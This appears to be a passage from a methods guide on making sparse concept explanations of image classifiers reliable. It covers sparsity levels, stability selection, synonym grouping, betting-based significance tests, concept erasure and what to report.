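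The analyst should then show the explanation at neighbouring levels, for example with 5, 10 and 20 active concepts. A concept that is active at all three levels is less likely to depend on the exact setting. If a concept appears at 5 and disappears at 10, the analyst should explain why, since another concept has probably replaced it. This advice follows from how lasso solutions change with λ, but nobody appears to have tested whether showing several levels helps readers.

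Held-out annotations are the best basis for choosing between levels, because choosing by accuracy alone may keep nearly every concept. To measure concept precision, a person only has to judge the concepts that are active in each image. With 50 images and 10 active concepts each, 500 yes-or-no answers give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers about the same image are correlated. Finding out what the explanation omits takes more work, since someone has to label the inactive concepts too. A compromise is to label every image for a dozen concepts that matter for the purpose. The images used to choose the level should not be the ones used to report its precision.

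### See which concepts come back

A single fit can't show how much of an explanation is accidental. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection (2010), a general method for sparse regression, repeats the fit on many random halves of the data and records how often each variable is selected. It keeps the variables whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π. Under assumptions that include treating all irrelevant variables alike, the expected number of irrelevant ones among those kept is at most

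q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of variables and q is the average number selected per fit. With 400 concepts, 8 active per fit and a threshold of 0.75, the limit is 0.32 irrelevant concepts. With 30 active per fit it is 4.5, so short explanations give a much stronger guarantee.

Applying this to a concept explanation of a classifier means resampling the probe images. SpLiCE fits a single image, so the analyst can vary its crop instead. The vocabulary should also vary in both cases. The analyst can regenerate the list or delete a random fifth of the words before each fit, and count a word's frequency only over the fits in which it was available. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit covers only resampled data, not resampled vocabularies.

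Oikarinen and colleagues show why the vocabulary should vary. They regenerated their ImageNet concept list with the same prompts and got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was almost identical, at 71.9 per cent, but the two models explained the same photographs with noticeably different concepts and weights. Some important concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries" for one image, appeared in both models' explanations.

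Canizales and colleagues tested a simpler check. They split the images of one behaviour, such as correctly classified cars, into two random halves and compared the most frequent explanations from each. These usually overlapped well. Longer explanations overlapped less, because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as different.

Near-synonyms cause the same problem for selection frequencies. In a hypothetical example, an analyst audits a skin-lesion classifier with a list of 400 concepts, fits the explanation to 100 random halves of the probe images, and keeps every concept that is active in at least 75 fits.

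| Concept | Fits in which it is active | Group | Fits in which any member is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| irregular border | 92 | irregular border | 92 |
| ruler | 48 | ruler, measuring scale | 87 |
| measuring scale | 43 | ruler, measuring scale | 87 |
| dark hair | 35 | dark hair, body hair | 51 |
| body hair | 29 | dark hair, body hair | 51 |
| purple ink | 12 | purple ink | 12 |

Before grouping, only "irregular border" passes, and the classifier appears to rely on a proper clinical sign. After grouping, the ruler passes too. The two words for it were active in 48 and 43 fits but together in only 4, so the group was active in 48 + 43 − 4 = 87. Without grouping, the audit would have missed the kind of cue it was meant to find.

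Grouping concepts makes it easier to pass the frequency threshold, so the analyst has to define the groups before seeing the frequencies, for example by a fixed cutoff on text similarity. If two unrelated concepts are each active in half the fits, independently of one another, at least one of them would be active in 75% of fits. The analyst can form random groups of the same sizes to measure how often groups pass by chance. Support for grouping comes from the algebra of correlated concepts and from language-model results on groups of unstable units. Researchers have yet to test grouping on explanations of vision models.

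### Find out whether the model uses them

A stable concept may still be irrelevant to the model. The first control is to apply the same selection and penalty to a random vocabulary of the same size, because random concepts can support surprisingly accurate predictions.

The next step is to test individual concepts for significance. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam) does this by betting against the null hypothesis that a concept makes no difference to the model's output, given the other concepts. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and, in each round, bets that outputs with and without information about the concept will differ. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy gains on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At a significance level of α = 0.05, the test therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20.

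The number of rounds also ranks the concepts, since the more important ones reach the threshold sooner. Wealth that grows by 10 per cent per round passes 20 after 32 rounds, while at 5 per cent it takes 62. The 5 per cent limit on false positives applies to each test separately, so testing 400 irrelevant concepts could give 20 false positives on average, unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests or uses a method such as Xu and colleagues' knockoffs. Synonyms also cause problems here. "Ruler" and "measuring scale" each add almost nothing once the test has taken the other into account, so both may fail, and the analyst should test them as a group.

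Intervening on concepts comes closest to showing which ones the model uses. For models without a bottleneck to edit, Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the embedding and search for two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, and an abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones, and ten or fewer explanations covered every image in most of the behaviours they studied.

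Such a result still depends on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, the most common abductive explanations from a ResNet-18 network included "taxi" with Ortho and "civic" with LEACE. Erasure can also be incomplete, even when it targets the right concept. For this network, Canizales and colleagues translate the embedding into CLIP's space, edit it there and translate it back. In one check, erasing "horns" lowered a separate detector's score for horns from 0.65 to 0.42, while erasing "wings" lowered the horns score only to 0.61.

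Some of the words that passed were absurd. One of the most widely applicable explanations for photographs of ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for satellite images of annual crops was "fairy". Erasing "sausage" removes a direction in the embedding that evidently carries information about ships, whatever its name. Editing the photograph avoids this ambiguity. In the invented audit, the analyst could paint out the ruler, or paste one into pictures that lack it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A few dozen such edits would probably show whether the model relies on the ruler better than any further analysis of the weights, as long as the edits don't leave traces that the model reacts to.

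### What to report

A reader needs the following to repeat the explanation or judge how far it depends on the analyst's choices:

- the purpose, and the kinds of word included or left out because of it
- the full vocabulary, its source (with any prompts), every filter and cutoff, and the words that the filters deleted
- the model and text templates used for the concept scores, any centring, and how well the scores separate images with and without the main concepts
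- the probe images and how they differ from the model's training images
- the exact objective, solver and λ, together with the number of active concepts and whether it is per image or per class
- the explanation at neighbouring sparsity levels
- concept precision on held-out annotations, with the number of judgements, or a plain statement that nobody checked
- selection frequencies over resampled images and vocabularies, before and after grouping synonyms, with the rule for forming groups
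- the same accuracy or erasure results for a random vocabulary of equal size
- the tests of importance, the correction for their number, and the interventions, including those that failed to change the prediction
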